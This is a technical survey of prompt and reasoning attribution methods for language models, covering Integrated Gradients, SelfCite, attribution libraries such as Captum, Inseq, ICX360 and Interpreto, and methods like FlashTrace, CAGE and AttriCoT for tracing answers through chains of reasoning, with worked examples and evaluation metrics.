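Developers often train a model to reason by having it imitate long worked solutions, known as reasoning traces. Much of a trace can be repetition or abandoned ideas. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) used Integrated Gradients to decide which parts are worth imitating. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and scored every token by its contribution to the correct final answer. They chose gradients over leave-one-out because deleting an early segment often changes little if the later text that builds on it remains.

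For a segment $S$ of $N$ tokens with scores $\text{IG}(o_n)$, they compute two numbers:

$$\text{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_n |\text{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\big|\sum_n \text{IG}(o_n)\big|}{\sum_n |\text{IG}(o_n)|}$$

Suppose one segment has token scores of 0.4, -0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has four scores of 0.25. Both have a strength of 0.5, but the first has a consistency of 0.4 and the second has a consistency of 1. The method keeps the strongest segments until they account for 70% of a trace's total strength, then drops any with a consistency above 0.8. It could keep the first segment but would drop the second. The reasoning is that a segment whose token scores all have the same sign is often a superficial restatement or a serious mistake, while mixed signs suggest that the model is weighing possibilities.

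This rule is not obviously right, since it can discard text that steadily supports the right answer. To check an early version, the researchers added segments to the prompt one at a time and had the model answer 32 times after each addition. The selected segments raised the share of correct answers more than the unselected ones did. The unselected segments were also more repetitive, and another model classified 49% of them as cut off before reaching a result, compared with 26% of the selected ones.

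About a third of the segments passed the final thresholds, and they contained 45% of the tokens. During training, the model still read the whole trace but learned to predict only the selected segments. Compared with training on every segment, this improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the model's outputs by up to 18%. These gains show that selective training can work. Whether Integrated Gradients is worth using for the selection depends on how it compares with methods that choose the same amount of text with less compute. One such method uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a model. The selected segments had lower perplexity on average, so the two methods may select some of the same text.

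SelfCite, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses ablation to train a model to cite its sources. A good citation should be necessary, so that removing the cited sentences makes the statement less likely, and sufficient, so that the cited sentences alone keep it likely. If $R$ is the statement, $C$ the context and $E$ the cited sentences, adding the two effects gives the reward

$$\log p(R \mid E) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

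In the meeting example with two mentions of Tuesday, citing only one of them earns a reward of 0, because the answer has a log-probability of -0.2 with either mention alone. Citing both earns $-0.2 - (-3.2) = 3.0$. The reward therefore encourages the model to cite every copy of a fact, and it requires no human labels. Once trained, the model writes its citations along with the answer, so users do not have to wait for ablations. However, nothing checks each new citation against the model's behaviour, so users must trust that the training worked.

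### Whether the scores help people

Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people about FeatureSHAP. They recruited participants through their own academic network; 26 were doctoral or master's students, and seven worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples of a prompt or program with parts highlighted as important, next to the model's output. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones, and whether the highlighting would help them understand the output and decide whether to accept it.

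The median rating was 4 for both accuracy and usefulness, although one example had a median of 3 for accuracy. The accuracy ratings measure plausibility. The survey had no comparison group, so participants might have given similar ratings to GPT-5-mini's scores or to highlights chosen by hand.

People's performance on a task is harder to fake than their rating of an explanation. Yin and Neubig had students predict which word GPT-2 would choose, and explanations helped slightly. A comparable test would give some programmers highlighted prompts and others plain ones, then count how many faulty programs each group accepted.

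The participants' comments suggest that highlighting parts of the prompt could help or mislead users. One said that seeing which functions the model had emphasised would help them reword the prompt. Another worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the ones that weren't highlighted.

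## Libraries and frameworks compared, 2019 to 2026

Libraries and frameworks for prompt attribution differ mainly in how many decisions they leave to the user. With a library, a programmer supplies a model, a prompt, a target, an attribution method and a way of dividing the prompt into units, and usually gets back an array of numbers. A framework has most of these decisions built in. In PromptExp (Dong et al.), for example, the user types a prompt into a browser page and picks a model, and the page shows the prompt with the more important parts in darker colours. The user can also mark off components, such as the instructions or a worked example, and turn the explanations off to save computation.

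Researchers use "library" and "framework" loosely, and many papers call a single method a framework. Captum's developers call it a library, but a 2024 paper about a competing tool calls it a framework. Checking what a tool requires and returns is more useful than relying on either label.

### Captum

Captum is a library from Meta for explaining models built in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. Its developers presented it at NeurIPS in 2019, according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. At first it mainly explained classifiers. Version 0.7 added support for explaining text generation, which Miglani and colleagues described in their 2023 paper.

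For language models, Captum offers leave-one-out (which it calls "feature ablation"), exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and Kernel SHAP. These methods can score any piece of text the user marks, from a token to a whole worked example. The gradient methods score only tokens. Version 0.8 added two of them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, though Captum's tutorial lists only Integrated Gradients. One of the new methods multiplies gradients by internal activations, and the other, GradientSHAP, averages gradients over random baselines.

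A typical call explains how the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" led to a list of hobbies. It takes five steps:

1. Load a language model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
2. Choose a method and wrap it in `LLMAttribution`, which adapts it to text.
3. Rewrite the prompt as a template with a gap for each unit. Here the units are "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and each can have a replacement, such as "Sarah" for "Dave".
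4. Call `attribute` with the target "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."
5. Plot the result as a grid, with the units along one side, the target's tokens along the other and a score in each cell.

The call returns one score per unit of the prompt for the whole target. With most methods, it also returns a score per unit for each token in the target. Miglani and colleagues published scores for the three hobbies, using sampled Shapley values and randomly chosen replacements.

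| Unit | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | -0.26 | -0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | -0.88 | -0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | -0.36 | -0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | -0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | -0.07 | -0.26 |

The paper describes these numbers as effects on probability, but a probability cannot change by 1.08. They make sense as changes in log-probability, which Captum uses by default. If so, "Palm Coast" multiplied the probability of golf by about 2.9 on average.

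The table also shows that a single score for the whole response can hide opposite effects on different parts of it. "Palm Coast" had the largest effect of any unit on both golf and hiking, but in opposite directions. Its three scores add up to -0.07, so a user who saw only the total would conclude that the city hardly mattered. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* explains that the library's versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP return only the total.

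The choice of units also limits what a user can find. When Captum's tutorial applies Integrated Gradients to the tokens of the same prompt, the highest-scoring token is "lives", which the template does not treat as a unit. Grouping related words makes more thorough methods practical. If the name and pronoun form one unit and the city and state another, only three units remain, and computing exact Shapley values takes only eight versions of the prompt for each set of replacements.

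Units can be much larger than words. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to label a favourable film review and scored four labelled reviews included in the prompt as examples. All four made the answer "Positive" less likely. The largest drop, 0.28, came from the only favourable example, "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which a developer might have expected to help.

If the user supplies no target, Captum by default has the model generate up to 25 tokens and explains that output, which may differ from the response the user had in mind. If the user does supply a target, Captum by default feeds it to the model one token at a time, to imitate real generation. Users can choose to process the whole target in one pass instead, which is faster but can change the probabilities slightly.

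Captum has reached version 0.9.0, which requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. Its developers have retired Captum Insights, an interactive viewer, but the attribution methods remain.

### SHAP

The SHAP package grew out of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 work on Shapley values and explains many kinds of model, including those for tabular data and images. According to Wei and colleagues, it handles generated text by treating each output token as a separate classification and scoring every input token for it. A 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer would produce 5,000 scores. These scores are useful for studying a single token of the answer but hard to read as an explanation of the whole answer.

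SHAP's default method for text is PartitionSHAP, which clusters tokens. The package can also work with models that return only text, by using a second model to measure how well a new answer matches the original.

### Inseq

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a library specifically for models that generate text. It works with most text-generating models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, including translation systems with separate networks for reading the source and writing the translation. Its developers used it to find gender bias in translations and to locate facts inside GPT-2.

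Inseq takes some of its methods from Captum and adds others. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) lists gradient methods, attention weights, LIME and three other methods based on altering the input. One of these, ReAGent, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a language model, which avoids some of the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. Another, Value Zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero inside an attention layer and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change. This measures how information mixes inside the model, which may differ from the token's effect on the answer.

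Inseq lets users explain an unusually wide range of targets, including each output token's probability, the model's uncertainty at that token and the difference between two possible outputs. In one example, an English-to-Italian system chose the masculine "il" over the feminine "la", and Inseq attributed the choice to the word "manager". The two outputs being compared can differ in length because Inseq can match up their tokens automatically. This makes it easier to apply Yin and Neubig's contrastive method to whole sentences, although the user still has to write the alternative.

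Inseq has a separate command, `attribute-context`, that finds the output tokens whose probabilities change most without the context, then attributes those tokens to words in the context. In an example from Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, GPT-2 is given the context "George was sick yesterday." and continues "His colleagues asked him to come" with "to the hospital". The command selects "hospital" and attributes it to "sick".

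Sarti and colleagues also used this procedure on a small model that was given Wikipedia passages and asked a question about Hawaii. The procedure found no important context for the answer itself, so they asked the question again without the passages. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it had learned the answer in training.

By default, Inseq's gradient methods discard the direction of a token's influence. Since version 0.3.3, Inseq has combined the scores for a token's embedding by their overall size and rescaled the results to sum to 1 for each output token. Every score is therefore positive, even with Integrated Gradients. Users who need the direction have to choose another setting.

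Gradient methods can need a lot of memory, and Inseq has two ways to deal with this. It can explain models whose weights have been compressed to 8 or 4 bits, and in one example it used less than 6 GB of graphics memory for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. It also works with Petals, a system that splits a large model across several people's computers. Inseq's developers used Petals to compute gradients for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model.

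The latest *inseq* release listed on Ecosyste.ms is version 0.6.0, from 2024. Development continued afterwards, with seven merged code changes in the most recent year Ecosyste.ms covers.

### ICX360

IBM's ICX360, from November 2025, contains three methods. MExGen scores parts of a prompt, CELL searches for an edit that changes the answer, and Token Highlighter looks for text that encourages a model to comply with a harmful request. ICX360 is a library because the user chooses among these methods, but each method is a complete procedure and leaves the user fewer decisions than Captum does.

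In Wei and colleagues' ICX360 example, a model summarises a news article. The user wraps the model in `HFModel`, which gives the library a standard way to run it, and passes the wrapped model to `CLIME`, the version of MExGen based on LIME. Setting the scalarizer to "prob" selects log-probability. The user then calls `explain_instance` on the article.

That call generates the summary, then runs MExGen's procedure of removing units and fitting a linear model to the results. The article has eight sentences, so if each sentence is a unit, the ten samples per unit used in MExGen's experiments would require about 80 model runs. The call returns the summary, the units and a score for each unit. Another function, `color_units`, displays the article with each unit shaded by its score.

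ICX360 finds and deletes sentences automatically, so the user doesn't have to write a template or choose replacements. But deletion can leave unnatural text, which Captum's users can avoid by choosing sensible replacements.

The example also shows a limitation of whole-response scores. The summary places the discovery in Shropshire, but the article never names the county. It mentions the town of Telford and West Mercia Police, so the model probably inferred the county from what it learned in training. The shading cannot show this because each unit has one score for the entire summary. Captum's grid would have separate scores for "Shropshire", which could show whether "Telford" made the model more likely to write it.

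MExGen and CELL work with Hugging Face models and with models that run on vLLM, software that serves open models over a network and accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Token Highlighter needs gradients, so it works only with Hugging Face models. ICX360 also includes a tool that removes parts of the input in order of their scores and measures the effect on the output, so users can test the explanations.

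IBM has released ICX360 under the Apache 2.0 licence and invites outside contributions. According to the project's instructions, Wei and colleagues tested the first release only on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. ICX360's quick tests check only that the software's parts connect, so users need to run slower tests or the example notebooks to check that the methods work.

### Interpreto

Interpreto (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a library for Hugging Face models that covers both classification and text generation. Besides attribution, it can search for concepts, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activations. Gabriele Sarti, who led the development of Inseq, is a co-author.

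The Interpreto paper lists ten attribution methods. Four alter the input: leave-one-out (which the paper calls occlusion), LIME, Kernel SHAP and Sobol, which measures how much of the variation in the output each input unit accounts for. The other six use gradients. The package's page, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, lists eleven because it counts gradient times input separately, while the paper treats it as an option.

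Users can choose tokens, words or sentences as units with a single setting, which defaults to words. They supply the prompt and the response, then click one token at a time in the response to see what influenced it.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "An interpretability open-source library is great," and the response continues "but, for HF language models, it is even better." When the user selects "models", the highest-scoring word is "language", which is also part of the response. As in Nguyen's translation example, a user who wants to attribute output to the prompt has to ignore the scores of generated words.

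By default, Interpreto explains a token's raw score (its logit) instead of its log-probability. This can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose only "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are possible, and adding a sentence raises the raw score of "Tuesday" from 5 to 6 and that of "Wednesday" from 4 to 7. The sentence's attribution for "Tuesday" is 1, even though its probability has fallen from 73% to 27%. With log-probability, the attribution would be -1. Users can change this setting, and probably should if they want to know why the model chose one word over another.

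Interpreto includes two faithfulness tests, which remove or restore units in order of their scores. Poché and colleagues recommend trying several methods and comparing them with these tests, because no method is best in every case. They describe the library as under active development and have tested it on more than 15 model designs. The package is at version 0.4.20 and has an MIT licence.

### Checking the developers' own comparisons

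A table in Wei and colleagues' paper on ICX360 compares it with six other tools on five features. The table shows ICX360 with all five and no other tool with more than two, but at least three of the features marked as missing from other tools are present.

Captum's users can define their own interpretable units, meaning meaningful pieces of text such as words or paragraphs, although the table gives Captum a cross for them. These units can be phrases, sentences or whole examples, as they were for "Palm Coast" and the film reviews. ICX360 differs in that it splits the text automatically, which Miglani and colleagues left to future work.

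Wei and colleagues also give Captum a cross for explaining a full response. This is wrong, because Captum returns a score for the whole target, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the same paper that it uses the log-probability of the entire output. They wrongly give ContextCite the same cross, though it can explain a whole response or any statement within it.

The cross for Inseq's units is debatable. Inseq computes scores for tokens, but it can merge them into words or longer spans afterwards.

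The column for contrastive explanations combines two different features. CELL finds a different prompt that would change the answer, while Inseq explains why the model preferred one output to another for the same prompt. Both tools have a tick in this column, so a user who needs one of these features could easily choose the wrong tool.

ICX360's row is also generous because it combines the features of three methods, none of which has all five. Only CELL gives contrastive explanations, and it doesn't score units. Token Highlighter scores units but needs gradients, so it cannot explain a model that is available only through an interface.

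This kind of error isn't unique to IBM. Poché and colleagues' own comparison marks Captum as lacking control over the size of units. That is fair only if "control" means a ready-made setting for words or sentences, since Captum's users can define units of either size.

The table below uses the tools' papers and documentation, and it separates requirements that differ between methods in the same package.

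| Tool | Library or framework | Access needed | Input unit | Target | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Library | Probability for ablation; internal for gradients | Any marked text for ablation; tokens for gradients | Whole response, and each token with most methods | Text generation, classification, images |
| SHAP | Library | Probability, or text with a second model | Tokens, which the default method clusters | Each output token | Explaining many kinds of model |
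| Inseq | Library | Internal | Tokens, with optional merging into words or spans | Each output token, or a contrast between two outputs | Translation, text generation, use of context |
| ICX360 | Library of three complete procedures | Text for CELL; text or probability for MExGen; internal for Token Highlighter | Words to paragraphs; tokens for Token Highlighter | Whole response, or a chosen reply for Token Highlighter | Summaries, question answering, jailbreaks |
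| Interpreto | Library | Probabilities or raw scores for ablation; internal for gradients | Token, word or sentence | One output token or class | Text generation and classification |
| ContextCite | Framework with one method | Probability | Usually sentences; also words | A statement or whole response | Finding which supplied text a model used |
| TokenSHAP | Framework with one method | Text | Tokens or longer strings | Whole response | Explaining short prompts |
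| PromptExp | Framework | Text, probability or internal, depending on the method | Tokens, which it adds up into words, sentences or components | Whole response, or an average over five output tokens | Writing and debugging prompts |

The access column lists what each method needs in principle, but the software can require more. For example, Captum's ablation methods need only probabilities, but its documented tools also require a model object that follows Hugging Face's conventions. Even if a commercial service reported the right probabilities, a customer would have to write code to connect it to Captum.

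### Choosing a tool

The user's level of access to the model narrows the choice of tools the most. A user with text-only access can use MExGen and CELL in ICX360, TokenSHAP, PromptExp's text-based methods, or SHAP with a second model. ICX360 has built-in support for Hugging Face and vLLM, but may need some extra code to work with another service. A user who can rescore a fixed response can also use ContextCite, and one who runs the model locally can use any of the tools.

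Prompt length matters most for methods that run the model once per unit of the prompt. For a short prompt with a few marked phrases, Captum can compute exact Shapley values. For a report of several thousand words, ContextCite or MExGen would be more practical than TokenSHAP, which would need thousands of calls to score every token.

Tools that explain one output token at a time need a lot of computation for long responses. With 20 steps of Integrated Gradients per token, explaining all of a 500-token answer in Inseq would take 10,000 forward and backward passes. Users who care about only one name or number can limit Inseq's analysis to that part of the response. For explaining the answer as a whole, Captum, ContextCite or MExGen would usually be a better choice.

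The remaining choice often depends on the task. Inseq suits translation and questions about why a model chose one word over another, and CELL suits users who want to know what change to the prompt would have produced a different answer. Captum's templates give the most control over what replaces removed text when a user is testing worked examples or instructions. PromptExp's browser page is easier for prompt writers who don't program, but its totals are biased towards long components.

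## Tracing answers back through chains of reasoning, since late 2025

Many current models write a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next one, so an attribution method can credit the reasoning for information that came from the prompt.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Ann has three boxes of four pens. She gives away five pens. How many are left?" The model reasons "Ann starts with twelve pens" and answers "Seven". If an analyst deletes the first sentence but keeps the reasoning, the model can still get seven by subtracting five from twelve. The first sentence therefore scores close to zero for the answer, even though the model needed it to write "twelve".

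### Stating the question first

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together he calls an Attribution Contract:

1. The score, such as a log-probability or a raw score.
2. What the analyst holds fixed.
3. The target output.
4. The process that generates the text. Most models write one token after another, but diffusion language models fill in a whole text over several rounds.
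5. The features that can receive credit.

In the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir", small changes to the contract produce three different questions.

| Question | Target | Held fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict this token? | "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words explain this token? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
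| Which prompt words explain the sentence? | "Le chien est noir" | The sentence itself | The prompt |

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. If a method attributes a false statement in a summary mostly to the words the model had just written, a user might conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error and try to change how the model generates text. Scoring only the document might reveal that a misleading passage caused the error.

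Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B as it answered 120 questions in at most 16 tokens each. The model's earlier output received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%, and the markers that structure a chat 36%.

PromptExp ignores the scores of generated tokens after the calculation, which gives different results from holding those tokens fixed during it. When Nguyen held them fixed, the new ranking of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.63 with the old one, and little more than half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing the score from log-probability to probability altered the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. The gradients of the two scores rank tokens identically at any single point, but Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the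 choice of score changes how much each point counts.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it can switch subnetworks as Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input. A switch makes the output jump, which the gradients don't capture, so the scores don't add up to the total that completeness requires. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% of the total with 20 points along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Adding more points, the usual remedy, is therefore unreliable on such a model. When Nguyen fixed the subnetworks to those chosen for the real input, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200.

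The scores were still useful. For 91% of targets, deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the target's score faster than deleting them in random order. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

### Following credit back to the prompt

Nguyen's answers were very short. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B was given a task of following a value through a series of variable assignments. The model's own text received about 80% of the credit for the answer when it answered directly, and over 90% when it reasoned first. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. These figures come from a single example, so they don't show how large the problem usually is.

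An obvious remedy is to attribute the answer to the reasoning, and then the reasoning to the prompt. Most methods then need a separate calculation for every reasoning token. FlashTrace, a method from Pan and colleagues, avoids this by treating all the target tokens as a single unit.

FlashTrace builds on ALTI and information flow routes, which score a token by how close its contribution lies to the vector it feeds into. In one attention head, source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the token's transformed value vector. Information flow routes would compare this contribution with the vector $y_i$ separately for each target token. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors over the whole target $S$:

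$$Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i, \qquad Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The value vector moves outside the sum because it depends only on the source token. For example, if a source has the value vector (2, 1) and two target tokens attend to it with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, its total contribution is $0.6 \times (2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6)$. FlashTrace then makes one comparison per source token in each head:

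$$\max\big(0,\ \|Y_S\|_1 - \|Y_S - Z_{j \to S}\|_1\big)$$

For $M$ target tokens, $N$ tokens in total and vectors of length $D$, this reduces the work in each layer from the order of $MND$ operations to $N(M + D)$. The only work that still depends on $M$ is adding up attention weights, which are single numbers. With 5,000 target tokens and vectors of length 4,096, the formulas imply about 2,250 times fewer operations. In practice, FlashTrace explained a 5,000-token target in under 20 seconds, while the information flow routes method took over 38 minutes.

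Most of the speed-up disappears when the target is short. On HotpotQA questions with 2,048-token contexts, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds, information flow routes 5.1 and AttnLRP 1.2.

Adding the vectors first can also hide influence. If a source contributes (1, 0) to one target token and (-1, 0) to another, the contributions cancel and its score is zero. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it harm their results.

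The second step of FlashTrace repeats the attribution. The first pass starts from the answer and divides credit between the prompt and the reasoning. The next pass uses the reasoning as its target, and weights each reasoning token by the credit it has just received. If $w_I^{(k)}$ is the credit that pass $k$ gives to the prompt tokens, and $\rho_k$ is the share it gives to the reasoning, the final scores are

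$$w = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \cdots$$

With made-up numbers for the problem about Ann's pens, and no credit for the question itself, two passes might give these results.

| | "Three boxes of four pens" | "Gives away five pens" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, from the answer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Second pass, from the reasoning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
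| Combined | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The first sentence moves from last place to first because it supplied most of the reasoning's content. A share of 0.21 remains with the reasoning. Further passes would divide it, but Pan and colleagues used only one repetition in their main experiments.

CAGE, an earlier method from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), traces credit back until all of it reaches the prompt. It uses a graph in which each sentence of the prompt or response is a point, and arrows run from earlier sentences to the later ones they influenced. Any attribution method that scores both the prompt and earlier output can supply the arrows' strengths. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the strengths of the arrows into each generated sentence add up to 1.

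If the matrix $A$ contains these strengths, $A^2$ contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because influence only runs forward through the text. Suppose the reasoning about pens depends entirely on the first sentence, and the answer takes 0.5 of its credit from the reasoning, 0.45 from the second sentence and 0.05 from the first. CAGE gives the first sentence $0.05 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$ and the second 0.45.

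Rescaling discards the absolute size of the scores. Two prompt sentences with scores of 3.0 and 1.0 get shares of 0.75 and 0.25, but so do sentences with scores of 0.03 and 0.01. If a model barely used the prompt and answered from what it learned in training, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the prompt's sentences. Walker and Ewetz also removed negative scores, because multiplying them along a path can make the results flip between positive and negative. As a result, CAGE cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer. In their tests, relaxing the rescaling or allowing negative scores made the explanations worse.

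CAGE's paths also do not distinguish between kinds of influence. In one example, a model had to list three of five facts from the prompt, and Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to trace the second and third facts it listed back to the prompt. CAGE also credited the prompt sentence behind the first fact. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already listed to avoid repeating it. The first fact could also have influenced only the style of the next two, in which case CAGE would still credit the sentence that supplied the first fact's content.

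Yuan and colleagues give a reason to add up every path instead of following only the strongest ones. In one question about a photograph, the part of the image showing an officer's cap was critical evidence for the answer. It ranked 164th of 176 parts by direct attribution, 51st when they followed the strongest path through the reasoning, and second when they added up all paths. Their method, VTRACE, uses almost the same matrix formula as CAGE, but with an extra factor that controls the weight given to longer paths.

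### RISE and MAS

Researchers mostly compare these methods with two deletion tests, RISE and MAS. RISE takes its name from a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers, and Walker and others introduced MAS in 2024. Both mask the prompt's highest-scoring parts first and rescore the original response after each step. The evaluation that Pan and colleagues released uses 20 steps. The response's score is rescaled to run from 1 with the full prompt to 0 when the test has masked everything it can.

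If $s_k$ is the rescaled score after step $k$ of $K$, and $a_k$ is the share of the attribution that belongs to tokens still in place, the two measures are approximately

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k s_k, \qquad \text{MAS} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \big( s_k + |s_k - a_k| \big)$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three units have 60%, 30% and 10% of the attribution, and masking them in that order lowers the score to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. RISE is the average, 0.13. The remaining attribution is 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so MAS is only slightly higher, at 0.17. If the method had ranked the units in the same order but given each about a third of the attribution, RISE would not change, but MAS would rise to 0.33. RISE therefore tests only the ranking, while MAS also tests the sizes of the scores. (The formula in Pan and colleagues' paper compares $s_k$ with the share already removed, which would penalise accurate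 scores. Liang and colleagues, who used the released evaluation, describe the version above.)

Walker and Ewetz report 80 comparisons of the same base method with and without the graph, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on questions about text, lists of facts and simple mathematics problems. CAGE lowered both measures in every comparison, with an average improvement of 11% on the first two kinds of task and 16% on the mathematics problems.

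Walker and Ewetz also inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of each mathematics problem. They measured what percentage of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With deletion as the base method, CAGE raised this percentage from 23% to about 43% on Qwen 3 8B. This is weaker evidence, because a model may not rely equally on every sentence that a person would consider relevant.

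FlashTrace also did well on the deletion tests, but tracing back through the reasoning contributed little. Pan and colleagues varied the number of repetitions on 100 multi-step reasoning questions from MoreHopQA.

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no repetition | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one repetition | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, three repetitions | 0.133 | 0.209 |
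| Information flow routes, repeated for every reasoning token | 0.116 | 0.193 |

Pan and colleagues' numbers do not support their claim that repetition significantly improves faithfulness. Nearly all of FlashTrace's advantage over information flow routes came from adding up the target's vectors. The last row suggests that tracing back through the reasoning can help if the method does it token by token, but this took 11.2 seconds per question instead of 0.72.

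The effect may be small partly because these tests rank only prompt tokens. Even if the reasoning receives 90% of the credit, the order of the prompt tokens can stay the same. Repetition changes the order only when the answer relies on some prompt tokens directly and the reasoning relies on others.

Tracing an answer back step by step matters more when the source is further away. *Tokengeist* (2026) studies agents' conversations, in which a reply may depend on something from several turns earlier. With averaged attention or AT2 as the base method, tracing each turn back through the previous ones made the links found between turns 23 to 44 percentage points more accurate. Direct attribution gave any credit to fewer than 20% of sources two links back, while tracing turn by turn gave credit to more than 50%.

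Part of FlashTrace's reported advantage also depends on which tokens are ranked. On a variable-tracking task with three parallel chains, Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace's top-ranked 10% of tokens contained 70% of the evidence, compared with 14% for information flow routes, an older method. When Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage, the figures were 72% for FlashTrace and 81% for information flow routes. Information flow routes had probably given high scores to tokens outside the passage, such as those in the question.

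Pan and colleagues also describe two ways FlashTrace fails. When many tokens each contribute a little, it spreads the credit thinly and can leave important evidence out of the top ranks. It can also give too much credit to formatting and connecting words. In such cases, they recommend treating its scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

### Scoring every step of the reasoning

A user checking a long solution may want to know where each step came from, as well as where the answer came from. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduced AttriCoT for this purpose in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It needs only the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed response, not access to the model's internals.

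AttriCoT divides the prompt into units $x_1, \dots, x_S$ and the response into units $y_1, \dots, y_T$. It then models the log-probability of each response unit as a sum of effects from the units before it:

$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{1}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{1}(y_\tau)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if AttriCoT has removed it. The $\alpha$ coefficients measure the prompt's influence on each step, the $\beta$ coefficients measure the influence of earlier steps, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. Because the equations describe how each unit depends on those before it, Wei and colleagues call them a structural causal model.

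AttriCoT estimates the coefficients by removing one unit at a time from the prompt or the response and running the model on what remains. Each run gives the log-probability of every later step, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. For a prompt of 10 sentences and a response of 90, about 100 runs provide scores for 4,905 pairs of sentences. AttriCoT averages the log-probability over the tokens of each step so that long steps don't dominate.

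With one removal at a time and no penalty on large coefficients, the fitted coefficients are exactly the leave-one-out scores, which measure only direct influence. In the example about pens, the first sentence would have a high score for "Ann starts with twelve pens" and a low score for "Seven". A reader can follow the two links from the answer to the sentence, but AttriCoT, unlike CAGE, does not combine them into one score.

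Like leave-one-out, AttriCoT also handles repetition poorly, and repetition is common in reasoning. A second version adds an equal number of runs that each remove two units. For 100 units, this covers only about 2% of the possible pairs, and the linear model cannot represent interactions between units. The second version improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by less than 1%.

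Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT by removing the highest-scoring units, up to a fifth of those before each step, and measuring how far that step's log-probability fell. They mainly compared it with a method from the 2025 project Thought Anchors that masks one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of that method, depending on the model. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the gap was smaller, and the Thought Anchors method did slightly better on Qwen3-8B. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because the test and AttriCoT's scores both use the log-probability of the text the model wrote.

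On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues got much worse results by asking a language model to rank the units, even when they used GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than the models it was explaining.

The scores also show that the model generally relied on the prompt most for its first reasoning steps and less as it built on its own work. The prompt's influence then rose again, peaking between about 50% and 80% of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues think the model may be checking its answer against the question at that point, but they have not yet tested this.

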